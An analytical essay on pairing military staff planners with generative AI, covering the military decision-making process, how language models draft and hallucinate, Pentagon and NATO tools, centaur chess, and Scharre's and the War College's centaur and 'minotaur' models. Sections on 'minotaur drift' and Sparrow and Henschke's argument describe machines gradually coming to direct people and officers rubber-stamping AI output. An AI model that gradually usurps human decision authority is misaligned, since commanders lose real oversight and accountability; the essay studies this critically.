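# The "Military Centaur": Human Planners and Generative AI in Staff Work

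## Military staff planning and the AI tools that assist it

In military staff planning, a group of officers turns a commander's mission into an order that subordinate units can carry out. Armies teach this as a formal method, and since December 2025 American officers have had commercial language models available while they plan. A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce likely continuations, which lets it draft, summarise and answer questions. The "military centaur" is one way to combine planners and AI, in which the humans lead the work, understand the plan and are accountable for it while the AI assists.

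Suppose a major on a division staff must brief her commander at six in the morning on a plan for a river crossing. At nine the evening before, she gives a language model the order from higher headquarters, the intelligence summary and the engineers' status, and asks it for a recommended course of action (COA), meaning one possible way to accomplish the mission. A minute later she has four pages in correct military format. The draft puts the crossing at a northern site, commits two battalions to it and gives reasons, and she can find nothing wrong with it. The commander will ask her why the southern site is worse, what happens if the bridging equipment arrives two hours late, and which assumption worries her most. She will have to answer as the plan's author, though she has only read it. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, describes reviewing a polished recommendation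 at machine speed as a different mental task from building one. How much the difference matters depends on why staffs build plans themselves.

### What a staff is for

Commanders have staffs because no one person can follow everything that bears on a decision. Intelligence and the condition of friendly units change by the hour, terrain and supply limit what those units can do, and higher headquarters keeps sending new instructions. Armies divide this work among sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics, communications and other functions. Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own field.

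An estimate is supposed to turn data into a judgement the commander can use. A staff that knows the division has 400,000 litres of fuel, for example, should tell the commander that the division can attack for a day and a half and must then pause. War on the Rocks reports that the Army found staffs tend to brief raw data instead, often leaving commanders no better able to decide.

*Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) describes the officers who do the daily staff work of the Pentagon, the US defence department. Their work starts with a requirement, then moves through assignment and analysis to a deliverable (a paper, a course of action or a decision brief) and finally to implementation. An operational headquarters follows much the same process, but against an enemy who is also planning. For a large problem, it may form an operational planning team, which *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa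 and Cantu, 2025) defines as a temporary group that draws expertise from across the staff to design and refine one plan.

Army doctrine expects planning to produce more than a document. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) calls planning "a continuous learning activity" and measures a good plan by whether it helps a force act effectively when something unforeseen happens. This is a demanding standard because the document does not cover the unforeseen, so the people who wrote it have to deal with it themselves. The guide's chapter on assessment adds that a staff must know why the commander expected the plan to work in order to judge whether the operation is working, so it should record that reasoning explicitly.

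### The seven steps, and what each one teaches

The US Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process (MDMP), a sequence of seven steps that runs from receiving a mission to issuing an order. *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 Army manual that later doctrine has replaced, already shows the same seven steps on its cover, with warning orders going out along the way so that subordinate units can start preparing before the plan is complete.

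Receipt of mission is mostly about time. The staff collects the higher headquarters' order, maps and its own running estimates, the commander gives initial guidance, and the headquarters issues the first warning order. By a long-standing rule of thumb, a headquarters keeps a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates. If the division must cross the river in thirty hours, its staff has ten. At this stage the officers learn only how fast they must work and what information they lack, but this shapes the rest of their planning.

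In mission analysis, the staff works out what the mission requires, what it knows and what it must assume. The order may tell the division to seize a ridge on the far bank without mentioning the river crossing, so the staff has to identify the crossing as an implied task. It also has to mark as an assumption that the bridging equipment will arrive on schedule. Meanwhile, the intelligence section prepares overlays of obstacles, templates of how the enemy would deploy, and a list of signs that would indicate which plan the enemy has chosen. The step produces a restated mission, the commander's planning guidance, criteria for judging courses of action later, and a shared view of the problem among the staff. Chapa and Cantu place divergent thinking, which is producing new ideas before sorting them, most clearly in this step.

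In course of action (COA) development, the staff devises possible ways to carry out the mission. The U.S. Army's guide breaks the step into six parts: assess the situation, generate options, array forces, refine the concept, assign headquarters, and prepare a sketch and a written statement. Arraying forces means placing units against the enemy on a map and counting them. One traditional planning ratio is three attackers to one defender against a prepared position. A planner who tests a southern site and finds the force a battalion short learns something that won't appear in the finished plan for a northern site. Someone who reads only the chosen plan misses most of what the staff learned from the options it rejected.

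COA analysis is a wargame. The staff fights each option on the map in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. An officer, usually from intelligence, plays the enemy as well as he can. The staff can't game a whole battle in the time available, so the guide offers three ways to narrow it: in belts across the width of the area, along one avenue of approach in depth, or inside a box around a single critical event. The main product is a synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what at which moment. The officers who took part also remember where the plan failed. If enemy artillery hit the northern bridge in the second turn, the major knows how a two-hour delay would affect the plan, and she can tell the commander when he will have to choose between pressing on and switching to another crossing site.

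In COA comparison, the staff scores the surviving options against the criteria it set during mission analysis, commonly in a decision matrix. Each score is multiplied by the weight of its criterion, and the results are added to give the option's total. Suppose the northern site scores 3 for speed and 1 for protection of the force, and the southern site scores the reverse. With a weight of 3 on speed and 1 on protection, the north wins by 10 to 6. If the weights are swapped, the south wins by the same score. Planners who do this arithmetic themselves see how much a recommendation depends on the weights, which are a judgement about what the commander values, but someone who reads only a fluent paragraph recommending the northern site may not.

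During course of action (COA) approval, the commander accepts an option, changes it or sends the staff back to work. The step produces a decision and final guidance. The staff also learns which risks the commander will accept and why, which it needs to know when it later has to adjust the plan without him.

During orders production, the staff write up the decision as an order covering the situation, the mission, the commander's intent, the organisation of forces, the concept of operations, the tasks for each unit and the coordinating instructions, with annexes from the sections. They also write a plan for assessing the operation. Writing exposes contradictions, such as a fuel annex that relies on a road already assigned to the bridging column in the movement annex. The two officers who discover such a conflict have to resolve it.

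This account describes the process as doctrine prescribes it, but real staffs often do worse. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for commanders and staffs, was written because trainers saw negative trends in how units planned during large exercises. It compares the process to a crew-served weapon, which takes time and training to master, and warns against treating it as a box-ticking exercise. A tired staff can fill in every template by hand and learn very little. A machine draft should therefore be compared with the planning that officers actually do when they are tired.

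When several services plan together, the American armed forces use the joint planning process, which Chapa and Cantu describe as the doctrinal approach to developing logical solutions to complex problems. Like the Army's process, it has seven steps. The first is called planning initiation and the last plan or order development, and the middle five match the Army's. Joint planning usually deals with larger problems over a longer horizon, and more of the participants come from different professions.

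### How a language model produces a draft

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, software runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts billions of its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The model estimates the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probability of each token given all those before it: p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Further training on instructions, worked examples and human ratings turns this predictor into an assistant that follows requests.

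The model writes one token at a time. After "The division crosses the river at", it might assign a probability of 0.4 to "dawn", 0.2 to "two" and smaller values to thousands of other tokens. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Many recent models use the same procedure to produce long intermediate working before the answer, which improves results on hard problems.

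Text generation itself includes no step that checks a sentence against the facts. The model tends toward true statements only indirectly, because they are common in the training text and because later training rewards correct answers. When it has little relevant information, it still produces text in the expected form, which is what a hurried reader checks. A fluent falsehood of this kind is usually called a hallucination, and the standard example is an invented source. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who writes Army manuals at Fort Leavenworth, says in Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* that this is the type he and his colleagues meet most often. He gives the example of a nonexistent article by a Colonel Jones in a 1994 issue of *Military Review*, and says that checking for such errors is part of his job.

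An invented article is one of the easier errors to catch, because anyone can check the archive. It is harder for a planner to notice that a draft allows engineers four hours to build a bridge when this battalion, with its current equipment, needs seven. Four hours is plausible and can't be checked in an archive, so she can catch the error only if she asks an engineer or already knows the right figure.

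Retrieval narrows the problem by searching a chosen store of documents for the passages closest to the question and adding them to the model's prompt before it answers. The model can then draw on the current order or manual, and the planner can check the answer against the original passage. The store might hold policy documents, such as the Pentagon documents that the GAMECHANGER application searches. In June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced GAMECHANGER's move onto GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform (CDAO, 2026).

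Retrieval can introduce errors of its own, since the search may return the wrong passage or the model may misstate the right one. The store may also hold outdated documents that look authoritative. The Army's 1997 staff manual, with its familiar seven steps, is still easy to find online, and a passage from it would seem plausible in a brief. When it launched GenAI.mil, the War Department (2025), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, claimed that retrieval and checks against Google Search make outputs reliable and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination. The announcement included no measurements, and "reliable" is too strong for a method that still allows these errors.

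An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a chain of steps with little or no human input between them, whereas a chatbot waits for the next question after each answer. Defense One (2026) gives the examples of running a scheduled search and executing an email campaign. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one of them. Surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to write its next request. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. An agent with access to the right databases could pull the engineers' equipment status, calculate bridging times, check road capacity and redraft the movement table while the major is on the telephone.

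When an AI agent carries out a chain of steps, nobody checks the intermediate results. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time and errors were independent, all ten steps in a chain would be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). This illustrates why a planner who trusts each kind of step may still have reason to doubt the whole. It is not an estimate for any fielded system, because real errors are not independent and good agents catch some of their own.

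### The tools on American and allied staffs

GenAI.mil is the AI tool available to most American staff officers. The Pentagon launched it on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok on 31 August 2026. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official news report, Lopez lists chat, files, projects and custom assistants as the core of ChatGPT Mil and includes planning among the document-heavy jobs it supports. Lopez also suggests that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing answers is useful, but models from different firms learn from much of the same public text, so agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three officers who reached their views separately.

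MeriTalk reported that more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million people had used the platform by the end of August. That figure counts everyone who has ever used it, so it is weak evidence of how much they use it for planning. In a message at the launch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and work the tools into their routines immediately.

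These assistants are accredited for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Plans for real operations are usually classified, so an officer can use GenAI.mil for training, exercises and much of the surrounding work, but not for the actual river crossing. The department is also moving to put AI on classified networks. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported in March that Gemini agents would start on unclassified networks, with classified ones to follow. According to SOFX's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Eight Tech Giants for Classified Military Networks* (2026), eight companies signed agreements on 1 May to put their systems on the department's most sensitive networks.

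The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme that used AI to find objects in surveillance footage so that analysts would not have to watch it all day. It now merges many data feeds into one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons. A Pentagon memorandum of 9 March 2026 set the end of September as the deadline for making it a formal programme with stable funding, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). In a public demonstration in March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed the system moving from a detection to "course of action" proposals. The phrase can mislead, because in his example it meant a choice of which asset should strike a target, which is far narrower than a plan for how a division crosses a river.

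Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, builds on the same foundation. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners. According to the release, the network does not select or strike targets on its own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

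Two products come closer to what the major in the example wants. Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model adapted for defence, runs on Scale AI's Donovan platform. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists its uses as course-of-action generation, adversary analysis and strategic planning. Thunderforge, a prototype that Scale AI began with Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025 for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe, is meant to draft operation plans and orders and to wargame courses of action automatically. Drinkall usefully distinguishes systems that gather and display information from systems that suggest what to do, because the second kind changes the choices a commander sees.

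NATO has bought its own version of Maven. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, dates the purchase to 25 March 2025 and names the user as Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO (2026) reported that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is now permitted to run on NATO's classified network. It accepts language models from different suppliers, including Meta and France's Mistral. The announcement gives the example of a 2026 exercise in which the system automated scripting and the opposing force's responses. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) likewise presents it as a workbench for the teams that build exercises. In Britain, Drinkall notes trials of a language-model training platform from the firm Hadean and an intelligence tool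 from Adarga. There is much less public information on allied tools than on American ones, and it covers purchases more than daily planning.

### The human's place, and three ways judgement slips

Official descriptions of these systems emphasize the promise that a human stays in charge. Three phrases describe how much control a person has. With a human in the loop, a person must act before a machine's output takes effect. For example, software drafts a change to the crossing order, but the operations officer must release it before it reaches the brigades. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can step in. Software might retime supply convoys whenever a road closes, and a logistics officer can stop a change. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene. The same software could retime convoys all night with nobody on shift.

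All three phrases describe who can stop what, but not how well that person understands what she is reviewing. A colleague who spent the night testing every assumption in the four-page draft is fully in the loop, but so is the major who reads it at five in the morning, finds it reasonable and signs it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Suppose the draft sends tanks over an existing bridge that, according to the engineers' report in the major's inbox, cannot bear their weight. She shows automation bias if she reads the report but keeps the route because she assumes the system took it into account. The bias can also lead her to leave the report unopened because the draft contained no warning. Canter lists giving in to this bias under high stress as a risk of automating staff work, and staff in an operational headquarters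 are normally under stress.

Anchoring is the tendency of the first answer people see to influence their later thinking. It can affect even a planner who distrusts an AI-generated draft. Suppose a major rejects an AI-drafted plan for a northern river crossing and asks her team for alternatives. The team proposes one crossing two kilometres further north and another with three battalions instead of two, but nobody considers crossing by night in boats or going around. The staff now has three courses of action that are only slight variations on one plan.

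Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, which saves effort but may weaken the skill. Every staff does it with calculators and templates, and usually benefits. But it can do harm even when the machine's answer is correct. If the northern plan is sound and the crossing succeeds, the major still hasn't arrayed the forces or fought the wargame herself, and after a year of this she may be slower at both. War on the Rocks warns that officers who stop practising unaided planning may be unable to do it when the network goes down or the data can no longer be trusted.

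## The centaur idea, from chess to the planning staff

A centaur is a mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. Military writers took the word from chess, where people and programs played as teams for years and left a record of how well the pairing worked.

### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He then developed advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game but chooses the moves himself. Some of the world's best players tried it at León in Spain between 1998 and 2002. Freestyle chess let a team use any mix of people and engines. In 2005 a chess website held a freestyle tournament open to anyone, and two amateurs with three computers won against a field that included grandmasters with their own machines.

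*Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs were so good at "coaching" their engines that they made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The paper calls this rule Kasparov's Law and argues that the armed forces should screen recruits for the ability to understand machine systems.

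A planning staff should be careful with this rule. It rests on one team's win in one tournament, and those amateurs could win despite being weak at chess because their engines were strong at it. If a language model allows four hours for a bridging task that takes seven, it cannot make up for a planner's weak knowledge of bridging.

Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, tested the idea on a larger scale in the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances from eight freestyle tournaments, played between 2005 and 2008, with 849 by computers playing alone, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Even in these years, the centaur's best, its lead depended on the measure. When Regan ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. When he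 ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams fell slightly short of an even share. He traced this to one series of computer matches in which the engines had two hours for the first forty moves. The freestyle teams had between 70 and 110 minutes for the same number, so the comparison was a little unfair to them.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who had helped to popularise the idea, asked in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) whether it was already out of date. He wrote that a human could cut off unpromising lines of search, notice where two engines disagreed and order a deeper look, manage the clock, and set a trap for an opponent whose engine had a known repertoire of openings. All of this takes time. Around 2008, Cowen wrote, the best human-engine teams still beat the best engines at ninety minutes a game. By 2013 some players on a computer-chess forum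 doubted this was still true, although a human still helped at a day per move. At thirty or sixty seconds a game, he thought the human had clearly added nothing for some time.

That last figure appears differently in military writing. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College write that the human adds no value when a player has thirty to sixty seconds for each *move*. At sixty seconds a move, each player would have forty minutes for a forty-move game, whereas Cowen's version allows one minute at most for the whole game. Cowen was also offering a judgement, and said that the whole question needed more systematic testing. Neither version is a finding on which a headquarters could base a time limit.

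The time limit soon mattered less. In Scharre and Sparrow's *AI* (2023), a War College podcast, the defence analyst Paul Scharre says engines have become so good that the human partner adds nothing and gets in the way. He reports that Kasparov now describes the human as a shepherd, who looks after several systems and picks the right one for each job.

There are good reasons to expect human planners to contribute for longer than human chess players did, perhaps indefinitely. A chess engine sees the whole board, plays by fixed rules, and can learn from the results of millions of games against itself. A division staff sees only part of the battlefield, and its enemy can do things that no rulebook covers. The staff can't know how good its plan was until the operation, and perhaps not even then. Still, the 2005 tournament doesn't prove that human-machine pairs are best, because chess later produced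 the opposite result.

### Scharre's centaur warfighting

Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, did most to bring the word "centaur" into defence. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argued that machines beat people at speed, precision and repetitive work in orderly settings, but that machine intelligence is "brittle" and fails, often badly, outside the conditions its designers planned for. People can adapt to change and handle ambiguity. He concluded that the best system combines people and machines, and that armed forces should follow the example of advanced chess.

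The idea reached the top of the Pentagon within months. In November 2015 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work made human-machine teaming a centrepiece of the "third offset", a strategy for keeping America's military edge through new technology. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, told the press that hybrid teams were the best in chess and would be the best in combat. He has since said that they are no longer the best in chess. His claim about combat never followed from the one about chess, because combat is a different activity, so it needs its own evidence.

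Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea* lists three roles for the human in this arrangement, drawn from Scharre's work: overseer, fail-safe and moral compass. As overseers, Scharre says, people command "at the mission level" and leave many of the tasks to the machine, so they must know when it is likely to fail. On the fail-safe role, Scharre (2018) warned in a set of slides that one failure can repeat itself across many systems. The same risk applies to planning, because a fault in a shared model could enter the plans of every division that uses it, whereas a tired officer's mistake spoils only one plan. For the moral role, Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports his example of a little girl he encountered as a soldier. He said a robot that followed the rules of war would have fired at her, and asked how anyone could write down in advance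 the difference between what is legal and what is right.

Scharre developed these ideas for weapons. His model case is a gun known as C-RAM, which the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke describe in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), an article that disputes his conclusion. The gun uses radar to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. It can find and engage targets by itself, but doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, which reduces the risk of hitting friendly forces.

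The C-RAM operator has one question to answer, and she can answer it without knowing how the computer calculated the trajectory. But a draft order for a river crossing contains hundreds of judgements, and an officer can sign it without checking any of them. Scharre does ask operators to understand their machines, but a major could know exactly how a language model works and still be unable to say why the southern crossing site is worse. Scharre's centaur model ensures that a person has authority over the action, but does much less to ensure that she understands the plan.

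Scharre also qualified his argument about brittleness. In 2015 he expected machines to remain limited "barring major advances" in computing methods that imitate the brain, such as neural networks. Language models are neural networks, and in the 2023 podcast he said that they could do many of an office intern's tasks passably and that their progress had surprised him. They still fail in strange ways, but a staff can't use the 2015 article to decide which parts of planning a machine is unable to do, and has to check again with each new model.

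### The War College's centaurs

Sparrow and Henschke named the reverse arrangement, in which the machine directs and humans carry out its decisions, the minotaur, after the creature with a bull's head on a human body. They expect it to be the more common form in many kinds of warfare. Writers at the Army War College accepted part of that prediction and tried to work out what its limits should be.

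In their Modern War Institute article, Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox call for "strategic centaurs", senior leaders who use machines to think faster but keep control of decisions at the strategic level, such as whether to fight and for what political purpose. They expect minotaurs to spread at lower levels, because speed wins tactical fights and humans slow things down, and they allow that this may be appropriate. But they refuse to accept a machine acting as a general. As a warning they cite Lavender, an Israeli system that, by their account, passed on the names of people it rated 90 per cent likely to belong to a terrorist group, after which a human analyst spent an average of twenty seconds on each name.

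This line is hard to maintain. The three authors themselves argue that in a fast war even a squad's actions can have strategic effects. If so, a minotaur at brigade level could commit the country to a course of action before the strategic centaur has considered it.

Barry and Wilcox published a second article on the problem for the Modern War Institute in May 2025. Their "neocentaur" covers all three levels of war but only thinking work. At the strategic level they again want people in the lead, now paired with "hybrid" AI, which combines a generative model with software that follows explicit rules. Commanders at that level face situations without precedent, and Barry and Wilcox argue that generative models cannot reason through them.

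Barry and Wilcox worry most about the operational level, where corps and division headquarters link battles into a campaign. These staffs have to respond to the current fight and also come up with original plans for what might happen next. For the intelligence section and the section that plans artillery and other fires, Barry and Wilcox favour AI that gives repeatable answers, to help with targets, terrain and basic courses of action over the next 24 to 48 hours. They would keep purely generative course-of-action tools away from the planning and logistics teams, because such tools may suppress unusual recommendations. The major who is planning a river crossing works at this level, and they would advise her against the kind of draft she asked for.

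They point out that robots at the tactical level still struggle to move through woods, mud and buildings, so the physical work of an infantry section will stay human for some time. But they call AI support for small-unit leaders' thinking a near-term necessity, because those leaders' choices can affect the whole campaign.

The article's most useful idea is "minotaur drift", a gradual shift from human-led to machine-led work that nobody decided on. A division operations officer quoted in the article said that a headquarters short of people or experience often finds it easier "to edit than create". For example, a major might write her own concept in January and ask the tool to criticise it, then let it draft the annexes by March. By June the staff might start every plan from the machine's recommended course of action, without any order or meeting having established the practice.

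Barry and Wilcox say that leaders must avoid drift at the strategic level and may permit it lower down "only by deliberate fiat". A change that a commander has ordered is no longer drift, so the phrase is better read as allowing a headquarters to let the machine lead on a named task, such as sorting air threats by urgency, if somebody with authority decides it and answers for it. The first article describes minotaurs as possibly appropriate at the operational level, but the second places the greatest danger there, in division headquarters during a crisis and in corps headquarters during a major war. This change makes the theory more relevant to ordinary staffs.

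### Deterministic AI and the bounded novelty theorem

The neocentaur depends on a technical remedy. Barry and Wilcox want AI to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A language model's answers normally vary, because the software picks each token partly at random. Engineers can remove most of the variation by having the software take the most probable token every time:

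xₜ = the token x with the highest p(x | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A planner who asks the same question twice will then almost always get the same answer. This makes the tool easier to audit but not more accurate. If the model's most probable estimate for a bridge is four hours, it will now give four hours almost every time. With the randomness left in, ten runs might have produced estimates from three hours to nine, and she could have seen from the spread that the estimate was unreliable.

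For fuel and movement tables, the right tool is a program that calculates from explicit rules, usually called symbolic AI. An earlier article by Barry and Wilcox in the War College's War Room (2024) shows why. It describes an AI adviser that Barry developed over ten years and brought to a wargame for 23 two-star generals. A student asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective, with no more than twenty metres between vehicles. The adviser answered about six hours and suggested ways to speed up the move, which led a Marine officer to propose a change to the plan. The article does not mention anyone checking the six-hour figure.

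A planner can easily check a symbolic program's calculations. Suppose 100 vehicles, each eight metres long, drive twenty metres apart at 15 kilometres an hour over an 80-kilometre route. The column is 100 × (8 + 20) = 2,800 metres long. Its first vehicle arrives after 5 hours and 20 minutes, and its last about 11 minutes later. If engineers report that the road allows only 10 kilometres an hour, the planner changes one number and the program recalculates the first vehicle's travel time as eight hours. A hybrid system could use a language model to turn the planner's question into these inputs and leave the arithmetic to the program. The model might still choose the wrong road, but the planner would see that choice among the inputs.

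So the preference for explicit rules is sound where the task is arithmetic, but the War College's own product is less well supported. In the Modern War Institute article, Barry and Wilcox say they are making the outputs of existing generative models deterministic, which they call "a simulacrum of symbolic AI". They say rigorous testing by Army wargamers has validated it, but they give no test design, error rate, or comparison with an ordinary language model or an unaided staff. In the same paragraph they urge the Army to invest in "the real thing", which suggests they regard their own version as a stopgap.

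They also cite "Barry's bounded novelty theorem". According to the article, it demonstrates that generative AI is unreliable and inconsistent and "uses deceptive anthropomorphism", meaning that it misleads people by behaving like a person. Barry and Wilcox also warn that models will suppress novelty unless people implement them properly. "Theorem" is the wrong word here, because a theorem is proved from stated definitions and assumptions, and the article contains no definition of novelty, no bound, no proof and no data. Researchers find out whether a particular model is unreliable or inconsistent by running it many times.

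A strict theorem of this kind, stating that a model can never produce a plan absent from its training text, looks false. At each step, a standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. The product of these probabilities is also above zero, so every finite text has some chance of appearing, including a plan that nobody has written before. (Some software discards the least likely tokens, which rules out some texts, but that setting can be changed.) Unusual plans may well appear too rarely to be useful, however. Researchers could test this by giving the same problem to a model and to several staffs, collecting fifty courses of action from each side and counting the distinct ideas.

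Deterministic output would do badly on that test, since fifty runs would return the same plan fifty times. Barry and Wilcox want answers that are both repeatable and original, but these aims conflict once the tool moves from calculating fuel figures to proposing courses of action.

### A definition for planners

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, offer a definition that depends less on the technology. They write that planners must understand the problem better after using these tools, because a human has to brief the plan and answer for what follows. Whenever generative AI undermines initiative or begins to erode users' ability to understand the plan or the mission, they should stop using it at once and work without it until they have regained their grasp of the larger concept. Wilcox and Metcalf call this behaviour central to the military centaur.

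The major has four good pages on her screen but no idea why the southern site is worse. By Scharre's standard nothing has gone wrong yet, because she is in charge and can refuse to send the order. Under Wilcox and Metcalf's standard, she should close the tool and array the forces at the southern site on a map herself. She can reopen the tool once she can defend the choice without it. Following this standard requires her to notice that her understanding is slipping, which is hard when the draft is fluent.

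For the stopping rule, Wilcox and Metcalf cite *Centaur in Training*, a 2025 War College paper by Barry and Wilcox on a war game with US Army North, the Army's headquarters for North America. In the next sentence, they write that this behaviour will help planners build and exercise judgement over time, citing page 149 of *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) by Anthony King, a British sociologist who studies armed forces.

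King rejects the picture of human and machine as equal partners, so he is an awkward authority to cite for the centaur idea. He treats AI as an instrument that people use. Barry and Wilcox took the opposite view in War Room in 2024, writing that their adviser "is a partner, not a tool". Wilcox and Metcalf's definition is closer to King's view, because it leaves the planner with all the blame for a bad crossing, which a partner could share. The image of one body with two natures blurs who is responsible, and King's picture of people using an instrument seems the better guide for staff work.

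### Four claims in one word

The term "centaur" now covers four independent claims: a human and an AI plan better together, a human stays responsible, planners keep their skill, and the staff can still work when the tool fails.

Chess shows what it takes to establish that the pair plans better. Testers have to compare the pair with people alone and also with the machine alone, on the same problem and in the same time, and the judges must not know who wrote which plan. If Q is the quality of a plan, the claim is that

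Q(pair) > the larger of Q(people alone) and Q(machine alone).

A test that compares officers using AI with unaided officers can mislead if it doesn't also test the AI working alone. The officers with AI might win only because the AI plans better than people do and they hardly changed its draft. Any result also applies only to the model and time limit tested. In about 2008, freestyle chess teams had a lead over engines playing alone in games with a ninety-minute time limit, but five years later players doubted that the lead still existed.

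Planning scores can't settle whether a human stays responsible, which is partly a question of law and regulation. The rules set out who may approve an order, but researchers can gather evidence on whether that approval means anything in practice. They can record how long the approving officer had and what information she could see. They can also plant serious errors in drafts and count how many of those drafts she sends back. The twenty seconds in the Lavender case is evidence of this type, because an officer with so little time may be formally answerable for a decision she had no real chance to make.

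Researchers could test whether planners keep their skill by measuring officers' unaided planning, letting them use AI for some months, and then measuring their unaided planning again alongside that of similar officers who had planned by hand throughout. The quality of the plans officers write with AI would not show how well they can plan without it. In the 2023 podcast with Scharre and Sparrow, Sparrow doubts that human generals would keep their skills if machines took over command and the humans stopped fighting real wars. This is reasonable but still a conjecture. Wilcox and Metcalf make a bolder claim, that using AI in the right way *builds* judgement. To support it, the AI group would have to do better in the final test than the group that planned by hand.

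The last claim, that the staff can work when the tool fails, is separate from the one about skill. Skilled officers can still be stuck if they kept their running estimates only in the system, or if their headquarters cut posts because the tool was doing the work. An exercise can test this by shutting the system down halfway through planning and timing how long the staff takes to produce a usable order. In some trials, it should instead leave the system running on false data, which is much harder to notice than a shutdown. Phillips-Levine and colleagues give the example of Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disengaged in a thunderstorm. Flying by hand, the crew pulled back on the controls until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic. Earlier flights on which the autopilot kept working could not have shown how a crew would cope without it.

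These claims can also conflict. A tired staff might get its best plan tonight by lightly editing the machine's draft, but making a habit of this may leave the same officers worse at planning next year. A commander who has to cross a river in the morning might reasonably accept that tradeoff. It is much harder to justify in a training exercise, where a weaker plan won't get anyone killed.

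## Arguments for giving machines more of the staff's work

Human chess players eventually stopped adding anything to their engines' play, and several writers expect the same to happen, at least in part, in military headquarters. Some only want fewer officers, while others expect machines to direct the people there.

### The minotaur argument

Sparrow and Henschke base their prediction of minotaurs on the gap between AI and robotics. Their reasoning runs like this:

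1. AI is mastering the mental work of war, such as identifying targets, ranking them and choosing routes, sooner than robots are mastering the physical work.
2. Armed forces will therefore still need people to load guns, clear buildings and repair engines at a time when they could hand much of the thinking to machines.
3. Teams that machines direct will react faster and lose fewer soldiers, so forces that want to win will adopt them.
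4. In many kinds of warfare, then, the machine will lead and people will carry out its decisions.

Sparrow and Henschke point out that machines already direct people in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software assigns goods to whatever locations will save collection time, so workers could not find an item without the handheld device that directs them to it. Sparrow and Henschke think military writers missed this pattern because the early successes with unmanned systems came in the air, where a machine doesn't have to cross mud or pick anything up.

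Sparrow and Henschke also explain how a machine could end up in charge without anyone appointing it. Suppose a soldier's headset combines the views of several drones and has usually been right about threats. Overruling it puts her squad at risk, so she stops, and its advice acquires "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". They suspect that the C-RAM gun, Scharre's model centaur, is already a minotaur because its operator is unlikely to contradict it. The same process could cause minotaur drift on a staff.

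The first two steps don't show that AI should take over staff work, though, because they compare AI with robots. AI could be far ahead of robots and still plan worse than officers do. The comparison does support using AI where labour is scarce. If twenty people can do either mental or physical work, and only people can do the physical work, it may make sense to give the mental work to a machine even where the machine is slightly worse at it. That applies to a gun crew or a warehouse, but not to a division staff, whose officers aren't needed to load howitzers. The case for giving a machine their planning has to rest on the machine doing it better or faster.

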